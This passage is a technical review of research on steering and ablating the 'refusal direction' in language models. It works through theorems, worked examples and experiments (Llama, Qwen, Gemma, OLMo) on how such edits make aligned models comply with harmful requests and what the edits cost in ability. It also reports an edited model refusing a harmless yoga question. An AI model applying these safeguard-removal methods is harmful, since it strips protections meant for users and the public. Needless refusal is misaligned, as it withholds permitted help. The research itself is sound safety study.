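This is the inequality that the proof in the paper's appendix reaches. The theorem in the main text reads differently:

B ≥ tanh(Δλc + arctanh B₀)

The theorem as stated omits a factor of one half that appears in its proof, and the omission makes a large difference. For an aligned model with B₀ = −0.9, a margin coefficient Δλ of 1 and a strength of 2.5, the stated theorem guarantees that B is at least 0.77, which corresponds to compliance about 89% of the time. The version in the proof guarantees only that B is at least −0.22, or compliance about 39% of the time.

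A simple case shows that the proof is right. Imagine a model with two possible first tokens, "Sure" at 5% and "Sorry" at 95%, and a push that separates their scores by just over 1 per unit of strength. The odds of "Sure" start at 1 to 19. A strength of 2.5 multiplies them by e^2.5, about 12.2, which raises the probability of "Sure" to 39% and B to −0.22. This is far below 0.77, even though the model satisfies every assumption. The error also affects a corollary about how strong a push must be to guarantee a given behaviour. The corollary gives a strength of 2.9 for moving B from −0.9 to at least +0.9, but the correct figure is 5.9. The extension to scores with a third, neutral label has the right exponent and also gives −0.22 in this example if no answer is neutral.

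The table shows the same model at a range of steering strengths. The last column gives the bound on helpfulness, introduced below, for a question that the unsteered model answers correctly with probability 0.6.

| Strength | Behaviour is at least (as stated) | Behaviour is at least (as proved) | Helpfulness is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1 | −0.44 | −0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 0.77 | −0.22 | 0.71 |
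| 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The slope of the behaviour bound at zero strength is ½·Δλ·(1 − B₀²), so it depends on the model's starting behaviour, B₀. The last factor is 1 for a model equally likely to comply or refuse, 0.19 for the model in the table and 0.02 for one that refuses 99.5% of the time. The favourable regime, in which a small push changes behaviour proportionately for almost no loss, is therefore weakest for models that almost always refuse. In such a model, the probability of compliance grows roughly exponentially from a very small value, and B hardly moves until the push is fairly strong. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a model with B₀ very close to −1 needs a stronger push before the linear effect appears. They illustrate the theorem with B₀ = −0.5, for which the factor is 0.75.

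The results so far apply to a single token. For an answer of N tokens, Wolf and colleagues require the margin to hold at every step, so the strength needed for a guarantee grows with the logarithm of N. For the model in the table, guaranteeing B above 0.9 over a 200-token answer takes a strength of about 11.2. At that strength the helpfulness bound is 0.30, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. With these numbers, the theory cannot guarantee a long compliant answer from a model that keeps its abilities. It doesn't rule one out either, because the guarantee cautiously treats every token as a new chance to refuse, whereas refusal depends largely on an answer's first few words.

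### The bound on helpfulness

The loss is quadratic because the increases and decreases in the wrong answers' scores cancel to first order. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.6 and two wrong answers have 0.2 each. A push raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. After exponentiation, the first wrong answer's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.33, while the second's falls only from 0.2 to 0.12. Their combined weight is now 0.45, so after normalization the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.60 to 0.57. Doubling the push to ±1 lowers it to 0.49, which increases the loss from 0.03 to 0.11, or nearly fourfold.

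The two changes cancel to first order, leaving only the squared term. Nothing cancels for behaviour, because the push moves all the compliant tokens in the same direction relative to the refusing ones.

On any one question the noise is rarely so balanced. It may happen to favour the correct answer, and then steering improves the result. To get a bound anyway, Wolf and colleagues split the wrong answers into those that gain on the correct answer and those that fall behind, and prove that

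P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·α·(1 − ε)·(1 + k²c²/2)]

Here P₀ is the probability of the correct answer before steering, and ε is the probability the model gives to tokens outside the most likely few. The curvature coefficient k, which combines λ, σ and a factor for the size of the noise, determines how fast the bound falls. The number α is the share of the wrong answers' probability that lies in the smaller of the two groups.

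With P₀ = 0.6, α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and k = 0.33, the bound is 0.77 at zero strength, although the true value there is 0.6. At strength 2.5 the bound is 0.71, still above the starting value. It drops below 0.6 only at a strength of about 4.7, so up to that point the theorem is compatible with no loss or even a gain.

The bound starts above the true value for any choice of parameters, because α is the smaller of two shares and so can't exceed one half. It can't guarantee a loss unless the strength exceeds √2/k, which is 4.3 for k = 0.33 and 2.1 for k = 0.66, the ends of the range that Wolf and colleagues later fitted. The theorem therefore proves that strong steering harms a model, but not that gentle steering does. The claim that the loss is quadratic near zero needs support from measurements or another argument.

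The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens. This probability is 80% for ten tokens but only 50% for a question with four lettered options. For such questions, Wolf and colleagues add a corollary that the average probability of the correct answer falls to at most one in four, the rate for random guessing, as the strength of the edit grows without limit.

The noise assumption also covers only questions unrelated to the behaviour, such as those about law or genetics. Harmful requests are closely related to the behaviour, so the theorem does not directly apply to the quality of the model's harmful answers.

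### The experiments on Llama models

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on two aligned models, Llama 2 13B chat and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They pushed each model towards complying with harmful instructions and, in separate runs, towards agreeing with racist statements. They also pushed the corresponding base models the opposite way. They used the first principal component of the differences between representations of contrasting texts as the direction of each push.

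To measure harmful behaviour, Wolf and colleagues gave the steered model 100 harmful instructions at each steering strength. An answer scored +1 if the model carried out the instruction and −1 if it refused, and they used the average score as an estimate of B. Sampling error alone gives that average a standard error of up to 0.1. They don't name the judge that labelled the answers.

On the Llama 2 models, B followed an S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change it from negative to positive for every behaviour. For harmful instructions, this means the chat model went from mostly refusing to mostly complying, as measured by a score that distinguishes only those two responses.

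They measured the model's ability with the same vectors applied. To test knowledge, they used 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science) and recorded the probability of the correct answer letter. To test coding, they used HumanEval. On both tests, performance peaked near zero strength and fell roughly as a parabola on either side. They described the decrease on the knowledge questions at strength 2.5 as "still not too great".

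The main plot behind that remark shows the aligned model only under the racism vectors. The harmfulness vectors, which are the ones relevant to refusal, appear in two appendix plots for aligned models, one of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU and one of Llama 2 13B chat on HumanEval. The paper has no table of values for either. The HumanEval plot is more informative because a working program takes many correct tokens in a row, while a multiple-choice answer takes one. According to Wolf and colleagues, the HumanEval plot has the same peak near zero and the same parabolic decline. The paper's central practical claim is that steering overcomes refusal while leaving ability largely intact. For harmful steering, the direct support for this claim is one knowledge plot for one model and one coding plot for another.

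### How far the test supports the theory

The fitted curves are weaker evidence than they look. Wolf and colleagues chose the values of the margin coefficient Δλ that best matched the measured behaviour, which ranged from 0.5 to 3. Their direct estimates from the scores of compliant and refusing tokens were only 0.1 to 0.3. They say the two differ because the direct estimate has to hold over the whole range of editing strengths, while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrow part of it.

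The missing factor of one half makes the mismatch worse. If the fits used the formula as it appears in the theorem, the correct formula needs coefficients twice as large, from 1 to 6, to produce the same curves. With a directly measured coefficient of 0.3, the correct bound for a model that starts at −0.9 is −0.80 at strength 2.5. The experiments don't violate that bound, because behaviour may change faster than a lower bound requires, but the bound predicts hardly any of the observed change.

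The fit for ability is better. The curvature coefficient k was between 0.33 and 0.66 when estimated from the curves, and between 0.1 and 0.4 when the noise was measured directly. Wolf and colleagues regard this as agreement, but it is rough at best, because the loss depends on k squared, so doubling k quadruples the loss.

An S-shaped curve was also likely whatever the mechanism. B always lies between −1 and +1, so any intervention that moves a model smoothly from mostly refusing to mostly complying will produce roughly that shape.

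The direct test of the margin is partly circular. Wolf and colleagues compared the 40 most probable tokens with steering to the 40 most probable without it. Steering has generally raised the scores of the tokens in the first group, and at the strength used to pick them, that group necessarily gains at least as much on average as the second. The test also compares the groups' averages, while the theorem requires the smallest gap between any two members, and it covers only three harmful instructions per model. The rate at which the gap grows with strength is still informative, and that rate came out too small.

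A subtler difficulty is that the harmful-instruction tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token. For a given instruction, the model therefore either refuses or complies, and it switches from one to the other at some threshold as the strength rises. The theorem describes a smooth change in probability for a single request, but in the experiment each response switches abruptly. The measured curve is smooth because different instructions switch at different strengths. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the evenly spread thresholds produce the linear stretch. In that case, the curve reflects how much the instructions vary, and a less varied set would give a steeper curve. Also, if the unsteered model refuses all 100 instructions, the measured B₀ is exactly −1, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that value at any strength.

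Wolf and colleagues used harmful instructions from AdvBench both to find the harmfulness direction and to test it, and they don't say whether the two sets overlapped. An overlap could make the push look more effective than it would be on new instructions, though this would probably matter less than in ordinary machine learning, because a single direction can hold little information about particular requests.

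The two-way score matters more because a judge that checks only for refusals counts nonsense as success, and nonsense becomes more common at just the strengths where the theory predicts the largest effect. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular values over long conversations, reports that raising the steering strength on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 4 to 5 hardly changed the shift in expressed values (from −0.33 to −0.35) but lowered the coherence score from 28.5 to 11.6. A plot of the values alone would not show this loss of coherence.

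Adding a neutral label to the theory doesn't solve this. In Wolf and colleagues' three-way extension, B still approaches +1 at high strength, because they assume that the push favours compliant answers over both refusals and irrelevant answers. That assumption needs to be tested for nonsensical answers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares steering across many behaviours, reports that coherence collapses under strong pushes. It also finds no correlation between how far apart the positive and negative examples lie in a model's representations and how well steering works. That separation differs from Δ, which concerns output tokens, but the result is a reason not to infer strong control from a wide gap.

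### Other evidence on the shape of the loss

The quadratic loss near zero has better support from elsewhere. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive both of the shapes from a different starting point, and their review of earlier theory does not mention Wolf and colleagues. They study a simplified model in which each text has its own freely trained vector and each concept is a set of tokens. Steering towards a concept raises its probability along a hyperbolic tangent, as before. They measure overall performance by cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a higher value is worse. For a small strength c they find

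increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½·V·c²

where V is the average variance, across likely next tokens, of how much the push favours each one. There is no linear term, and the reason has nothing to do with random noise. Training has already brought the simplified model to the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so a small step in any direction costs only a squared amount.

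This result describes the actual loss, unlike Wolf and colleagues' upper bound. It assumes a perfectly trained model, but chat models have had further training that moves them away from the minimum loss on ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore measured the loss of real models (eleven across all their experiments) on a million tokens of web text and found the same U shape around zero. They conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". For small pushes, the degradation may be too slight to matter.

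They also describe how, as the strength grows without limit, the edit outweighs everything else in the representation and the model's output stops depending on the prompt. The loss then levels off, because it can't get worse than that of a model that ignores the text. Wolf and colleagues' guarantee that B approaches +1 has no practical meaning in this regime, since a model that ignores the request can't be answering it, whatever the judge records. Their assumption of a proportional shift also fails here, because real models rescale their representations before computing scores. Even at lower strengths, the results sometimes departed from the S-shaped curve, when punctuation became more probable than any word related to the concept. The tests covered traits and topics such as "evil", "joy" and mathematics, but not refusal.

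*Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a geometric explanation of the same decline. In this account, training confines a model's representations to a limited region, and steering pushes them outside it, so the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. This weakens both general ability and the intended change in behaviour, which would explain why the behavioural curve can stop rising at high steering strength.

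Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of steering on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It used 29 *features*, directions that an automatic method had extracted and labelled by the kind of text that activates them. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed close to normal between −5 and 5. Outside that range it dropped sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable.

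A quadratic loss produces a curve with a flat top and steep sides, and Wolf and colleagues cite Anthropic's study as complementary evidence. The study can't show whether the loss inside the "sweet spot" is small or zero, because Anthropic estimated each probability from only ten samples per question and describes the results as noisy. Its factor of 5 isn't comparable with Wolf and colleagues' 2.5, because the two scales have different units. The features concerned social bias and political views, so the study didn't measure harmful compliance.

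Its results on side effects fit the theory less well. A feature labelled as awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. When the researchers moved a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5, the share of anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6%. A feature about immigration changed that share by 3.9%.

A purely quadratic effect is the same at −5 as at 5, so any difference between the two must come from something that depends on the direction of the push. Side effects on neighbouring topics therefore appear to be partly linear and systematic. The noise assumption is reasonable for a genetics question under a harmfulness vector, but it is probably wrong for topics the model associates with the pushed behaviour, where even a gentle push may have noticeable side effects.

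### Whether the damage is avoidable

If the loss of ability came from noise that every push must add, an editor could only accept it or push less. More recent work treats it as something an editor can reduce. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change in a representation along all the meaningful directions other than the target:

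damage = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)

Here x and x′ are the representation before and after steering, and Σ is a table of weights. The weights are estimated from ordinary text, so that a change counts as more damaging in directions the model uses heavily. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and their weights in Σ are 1 and 9. A shift of (1,0) then does damage of 1, and an equally long shift of (0,1) does damage of 9. Doubling the first shift to (2,0) raises its damage to 4.

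So the damage is still quadratic in the size of the shift, in agreement with Wolf and colleagues, but the coefficient now depends on the shift's direction. Many shifts can bring a representation equally close to the target direction, and an editor can look for the least harmful one. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that does this while keeping the representation's length constant.

They tested the method on four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using HarmBench to measure harmful compliance and short versions of six standard tests to measure ability. On Gemma 2 9B, ordinary vector addition had lowered performance by 10–20% by the time 30–40% of the harmful requests succeeded. At equal success rates, their method scored up to 20% higher on the ability tests than ordinary vector addition.

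It is unclear how much of that gain comes from weighing the directions. Nguyen and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one that rotates the representation towards the target, keeps its length and ignores Σ. Averaged over all strengths, the two performed almost equally. Success rates on the four models differed by −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points and ability by at most about 0.3 points, with only 100 questions per test. If both methods beat plain addition by similar amounts, most of the gain probably comes from keeping the length constant. However, averaging over all strengths could hide a larger difference at the useful ones.

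As evidence that their measure of collateral damage matters, Nguyen and colleagues report that its correlation with accuracy is stronger than −0.9 on each of the six tests in one model. But they got the different data points largely by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering raises the damage and lowers accuracy, so almost anything that grows with steering strength would correlate well with the loss of accuracy.

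Another way to reduce the loss of general ability is to steer for less time. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, apply existing steering vectors only to the last token of the prompt, or to a short span that starts there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the behavioural effect of continuous steering and preserved more general ability. Wolf and colleagues' theory has no term for duration, and their extension to long answers assumes steering at every token. If brief steering can produce most of the behavioural effect, then their comparison of the two effects at equal steering strength overstates how much general ability must be lost to change behaviour.

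An editor can also steer selectively. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a defence that pushes models towards refusal with a vector computed from each representation and constrained to be close to zero for harmless requests. As the researchers raised the strength, the representations of harmless requests stayed largely unchanged, while competing methods lost usefulness as they gained safety. Selective steering therefore breaks the link between strength and noise on which the helpfulness theorem depends. This is close to ideal for a defender, who wants to preserve the model's ability to answer harmless requests. But when an aligned model is pushed towards harm, the danger is limited by its competence at answering harmful requests, and a selective push still acts on those requests at full strength, so it can still reduce that competence.

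A correction can also target the systematic side effects that Anthropic observed. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary steering towards one value raised the intended value and unintended ones roughly in proportion. Adjusting the steering for the overlap between the values' directions raised the intended value while keeping the spillover below 50%. The estimates are noisy, and differences of ten percentage points between neighbouring steering strengths could be due to chance.

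These studies undermine the idea that the loss of ability has a fixed size, but they do not contradict its quadratic shape. Wolf and colleagues note that steering is in one respect cruder than further training, because it takes a single large step in one direction, while training takes many small steps and can preserve other behaviour along the way. An edit that changes representations less on unrelated questions should reduce ability less. Directional ablation may be such an edit because it does not add a fixed vector, and the experiments that use it report a small loss.

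## Experiments that remove the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested on Llama 3 8B whether directional ablation changes a model's answers to harmless instructions less than steering does. They collected the original model's answers to 100 harmless instructions and measured how well each edited version predicted them. The original model gave the tokens of its own answers a geometric mean probability of 82%. This mean was 81% after they ablated the refusal direction and 64% after they steered the model by subtracting the same direction as a fixed vector. Each edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%.

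Ablation hardly moves the representations of harmless requests, because they already lie near the point where ablation would put them, whereas the fixed vector pushes them past that point. Ablation is therefore also better for finding out what refusal depends on, since it has less effect on everything else.

### Removal and addition

Arditi and colleagues ran their main experiments on 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found one refusal direction for each model, then ablated it throughout the model for 100 harmful requests and added it at a single layer for 100 harmless ones. Without editing, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Ablation made them answer harmful requests. They refused harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B declined to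 list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it. If a model stops refusing when it loses only this component, the component was necessary for refusal under those conditions, but it may not produce refusal by itself. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that more of it makes the model refuse even when nothing in the request calls for a refusal. A direction that passes both tests contributes to refusal rather than merely correlating with it.

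Llama Guard 2 labelled 85% of the ablated Llama 3 8B model's answers unsafe, compared with 3% before the edit. Only 1% of the ablated model's answers contained a refusal phrase, so at least 14% contained no refusal phrase but were still labelled safe.

Two checks rule out simpler explanations for why ablation works. Arditi and colleagues found that an ablated Llama 3 8B could still repeat a sentence of refusal when asked to, so ablation does not work by blocking the words of an apology. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing any one of five random directions from OLMo 3 7B changed the outcome for none of 100 harmful requests, so not just any disturbance of this kind stops a model from refusing.

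The evidence that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal is uneven across models. While choosing the directions, Arditi and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to open with a refusal when the direction was added during a harmless request. The average log-odds were 7.7 for Llama 3 8B, which is near certainty, but only 0.13 for Llama 3 70B, or about 53%. They selected each direction from many candidates because, on a separate set of requests, removing it reduced refusals and adding it induced them. The results on new requests therefore show that these effects generalise, but not that a typical difference between harmful and harmless requests would control refusal, and Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as an "existence proof".

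Further support comes from an attack that doesn't edit the model's internals. Arditi and colleagues took a meaningless string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing and added it to 128 harmful requests. The string made the refusal direction about as weak as it is for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it strong. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This jailbreak therefore suppresses the same direction that ablation removes, but they analysed only one string on one small model.

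### The system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, often with instructions about tone and safety. Arditi and colleagues tested six of their ablated models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that the HarmBench classifier counted as successful attacks.

| Model | Unedited, default prompt | Ablated, default prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
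|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Llama 2 7B, the same edit succeeded on 36 requests with the system prompt and on 127 without it. Llama 2 seems to respond more to system prompts than Qwen does. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidance and Qwen's is one short, neutral sentence, so the researchers tested the ablated Qwen models with Llama 2's prompt. Success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, ablated Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0% success with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and ablated Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

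A written instruction in the system prompt can still keep an ablated Llama 2 from giving harmful answers, so the model must have some other way to avoid giving them. This limits the claim that refusal needs the direction. The instruction may work through the model's general ability to follow instructions, as a request to write in French would. The main experiment could not have revealed this effect because it gave Llama 2 no system prompt. The HarmBench figures also don't show whether the model refused or gave harmless answers in the runs with a system prompt, since the classifier counts both as failed attacks.

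Anyone who has downloaded a model can leave out its system prompt, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for the risk of releasing weights. The prompt protects only when someone other than the user controls it, such as a company running the model on its own servers.

### Other languages and a later replication

All of these requests were in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 more languages and tested models from four families. Removing a direction computed from English requests greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. They also computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests. In the three models they tested, removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language in which the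 models normally refuse.

Yoruba is the partial exception. Even without editing, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English, so there was little refusal to remove. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Adding it lowered compliance to zero in most other languages but only to 28% in Yoruba. WildGuard labelled the answers after they were translated back into English, and the figures count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. Some of the compliance in Yoruba may therefore come from models that misunderstood the request.

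Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel. They also measured how cleanly each model separated harmful from harmless requests, using the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups lie far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. They think the model uses much the same direction in every language but often fails to represent harmful non-English requests as clearly harmful. The score predicts refusal imperfectly, since Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, but the model hardly refuses in Yoruba.

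The shared direction is specific to each model. Frank, studying political censorship, found that a direction taken from one model was useless in another.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a replication from September 2026, reports less uniform results from the same kind of edit on three instruction-tuned models. The refusal rate fell from 100% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 7B, but only from 90.0% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper concludes that how easily refusal can be removed depends on the model family.

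That conclusion is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues almost eliminated refusal in the same Llama model. They ablated the direction throughout the model, as the original study did, whereas the replication edited the weights of a single layer. Wang and colleagues also used different requests and a different judge, but the smaller edit is the most likely reason for the replication's smaller effect. The replication does show that a one-layer edit is enough for some models but not others.

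In a further experiment in the same paper, subtracting the refusal direction from OLMo 3's running total after one layer raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%, whereas the edit to one layer's weights had ended refusal entirely. After the subtraction, the model newly refused 33 of the 100 requests and newly complied with 17. The subtraction would be expected to have the stronger effect, because it removes what all the earlier layers have written along the direction, while the weight edit removes only what one layer writes. The two experiments used different layers, which may partly explain the result, but the paper does not fully explain it. A claim that a model "resists ablation" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the edit.

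### What ablation costs

Removing the refusal direction seems to have little effect on standard test scores. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 on MMLU before Arditi and colleagues edited its weights and 79.8 after. Across their 13 models, scores fell by an average of 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.8 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Without Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8, the average GSM8K drop would be 0.3 points. Changes on tests of school science and common sense were similarly small.

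TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer falsely, such as those about conspiracies, stereotypes and popular misconceptions. Scores fell in all 13 models. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family and reached 5.9 points in Yi 6B. If the edit had no effect and the models' errors were independent, all 13 scores would fall about once in 8,000 trials.

One question in the test asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The edited version said that there was no definitive proof, but it speculated about motives for a cover-up instead of objecting to the question. Correcting a false premise resembles refusing because both go against the request as the user phrased it, and the refusal direction may contribute to both. Alternatively, the direction may partly encode false claims as a topic, because some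 of the harmful requests ask for misinformation. Arditi and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues (2023) saw the same fall after removing safety training by fine-tuning, which involves no averaging over requests. This result favours the first explanation, though not decisively.

Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, argues that ordinary ablation does far more damage than benchmarks suggest. He measures the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On Wikipedia text, ablation raised perplexity from 7.27 to 8.83 in a Qwen model with two billion parameters and from 14.18 to 15.18 in a Ministral model with 14 billion. In a smaller Ministral model it barely changed.

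He attributes this to an imprecise refusal direction. The direction is the difference between the model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests, so it also includes other differences between them, such as grammar and subject. In the smallest Qwen model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. Removing the refusal direction would then also remove a little of each.

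The claim about logic and code is an inference, because Cristofano never tested either in a model with ordinary ablation. He measured perplexity on mathematics and code only for the original models and for his own corrected version of the edit. The overlaps are also hard to interpret, partly because he computed each concept direction from only 20 to 30 prompts. A cosine of 0.22 means that two directions share about 5% of their squared length. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many dimensions the model actually uses where the directions are measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives 0.41 as the cosine that unrelated directions seldom exceed at the token where OLMo 3 begins its answer.

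The two studies' results disagree on the one quantity both measured, which is loss. Arditi and colleagues reported the loss on ordinary web text as well as benchmark scores, and Cristofano reported perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. The largest increase after ablation that Arditi and colleagues found was 0.027. The increases in Cristofano's five models were 0.195, 0.065, 0.110, 0.002 and 0.068, and four of these are between 2.4 and 7.2 times the largest in the earlier study.

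The choice of direction probably explains much of this. Arditi and colleagues rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's first-token predictions on harmless requests by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. The ordinary edits in Cristofano's study had divergences of 0.097 to 2.088 on Wikipedia text, so only one would have met that limit, though the two studies measured divergence on different texts. His corrected edit left perplexity within 0.06 of the original in all five models, with refusal at 2% or less. If so, his results support the earlier study's practical conclusion that removing a refusal direction does little damage unless the direction is poorly chosen.

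Neither study tested whether an ablated model can still write working programs. This is a serious omission, because when Young tested a corrected editing method, a Gemma model's performance fell far more on coding than on knowledge. The claim that ablation barely reduces performance applies only to multiple-choice knowledge, common sense and school mathematics.

In the September 2026 replication, the edit also made one model worse at moral judgement. Llama 3.1 8B judged 29 of 48 short scenarios correctly after the edit, down from 36. Removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy almost unchanged. At half strength, the edit lowered the score by four scenarios while the refusal rate was still 90%, so the loss did not depend on the model ceasing to refuse. OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed no loss beyond the range of the random edits. Forty-eight scenarios is a small test, but the result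 resembles the one on TruthfulQA. The clearest losses occur on tasks whose subject is close to refusal, where the noise model of Wolf and colleagues does not apply.

### One direction, a cone or several

The experiments show that each model has a direction whose removal stops most refusals. The phrase "a single direction" could suggest that no other direction has this effect, which the experiments don't establish.

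Wollschläger and colleagues report a cone of directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, and every direction in it can control refusal. A cone built from two directions r₁ and r₂ contains every sum a·r₁ + b·r₂ in which a and b are not negative. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, and all 11 have nearly the same effect on how often a model refuses.

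These findings sound incompatible, but a small example can satisfy all of them. Suppose representations have three numbers and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 2. A harmful request gives x = (3, 0, 0). Take two directions with a cosine of 0.5 between them:

r₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and r₂ = (1, 0, 1)/√2

Ablating r₁ turns x into (1.5, −1.5, 0), and ablating r₂ turns it into (1.5, 0, −1.5). The first number is below 2 in both cases, so either edit stops the refusal. Ablating an equal mixture of the two lowers the first number to 1, and every other direction in the cone also lowers it to 1.5 or less. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless request raises the first number until it causes a refusal. Infinitely many directions therefore pass both the removal and addition tests, even though refusal here depends on a single number.

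The example also shows why a direction that passes both tests may be imprecise. Each of the two directions changes a number unrelated to refusal, which is the kind of side effect Cristofano describes.

It is not known whether real models work like this. The finding that 11 directions produce almost the same trade-off is consistent with their all acting on a single shared quantity, but a cone could equally arise from several mechanisms that each contribute to refusal. Researchers could test this by ablating one direction and checking whether the others still have their effect. If they all act on one shared quantity, the first ablation should weaken the effects of the others.

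Models may refuse different kinds of requests through separate mechanisms. Frank compared the direction for politically sensitive questions with the direction for harmful requests in models from four laboratories. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in three cases, with a cosine of about 0.05, but almost coincided in the early layers in the fourth, with a cosine of 0.93. Where the directions are nearly perpendicular, removing one need not affect the other.

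The dispute matters less for assessing robustness than for defending a model. An editor needs only one direction that works, but protecting that direction would not help a defender if editing other directions in the cone could have the same effect.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Findings on jailbreak strings add to the evidence from Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. Arditi and colleagues point out that Zou and colleagues (2023) reported that such strings hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness. But the string Arditi and colleagues tested strongly suppressed the refusal direction. If both results hold for the same models, a string can stop a model from refusing while it still represents the request as harmful.

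*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* investigates what information a model uses when deciding whether to refuse. The experiment uses pairs of requests that are worded alike but differ in harmfulness, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about handling it honestly. It copies internal values from the model's run on one request into its run on the other and measures how much the model's tendency to refuse changes. It then repeats this, copying only part of the information, to find out which part affects refusal.

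In OLMo 3, copying a single direction for harm transferred about 33% of the full effect on refusal, while copying the 16 main directions for general moral content transferred 24%. For moral judgement, copying one of these general directions transferred 5% of the full effect, and copying all 16 transferred 66%. The paper infers that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and make little use of its broader moral knowledge. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment used only 42 pairs. The most direct test of whether refusal and judgement differ gave a gap of 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

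The same experiment gave a different result in Llama 3.1, whose moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Refusal and judgement therefore seem to rely on much the same information in Llama, which would explain why the edit damaged its moral judgement but not OLMo's.

If recognition and refusal are separate, ablation should leave recognition intact. In all three models of the replication, a simple classifier trained on the edited model's representations still identified moral content with 100% accuracy. This rules out a large loss of recognition, but a modest loss might not have lowered the score. The judgement test is more demanding because the model has to use what it represents, and Llama's score on it fell.

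### Why so small an edit can be enough

Safety fine-tuning only has to change a model's responses to harmful requests, and the usual training does not reward changes to its knowledge. A mechanism that selects between answering and refusing is enough to meet the training objective, and researchers can later find and disable that mechanism by editing the model's internal representations.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identified the weights that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks, and found that removing them degraded safety while preserving usefulness. These were only a few per cent of the model's weights, though 3% of a model with seven billion parameters is still about 200 million numbers. Ablating the refusal direction is a small change in a different sense, because it removes only one dimension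 out of several thousand, even though it can alter every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

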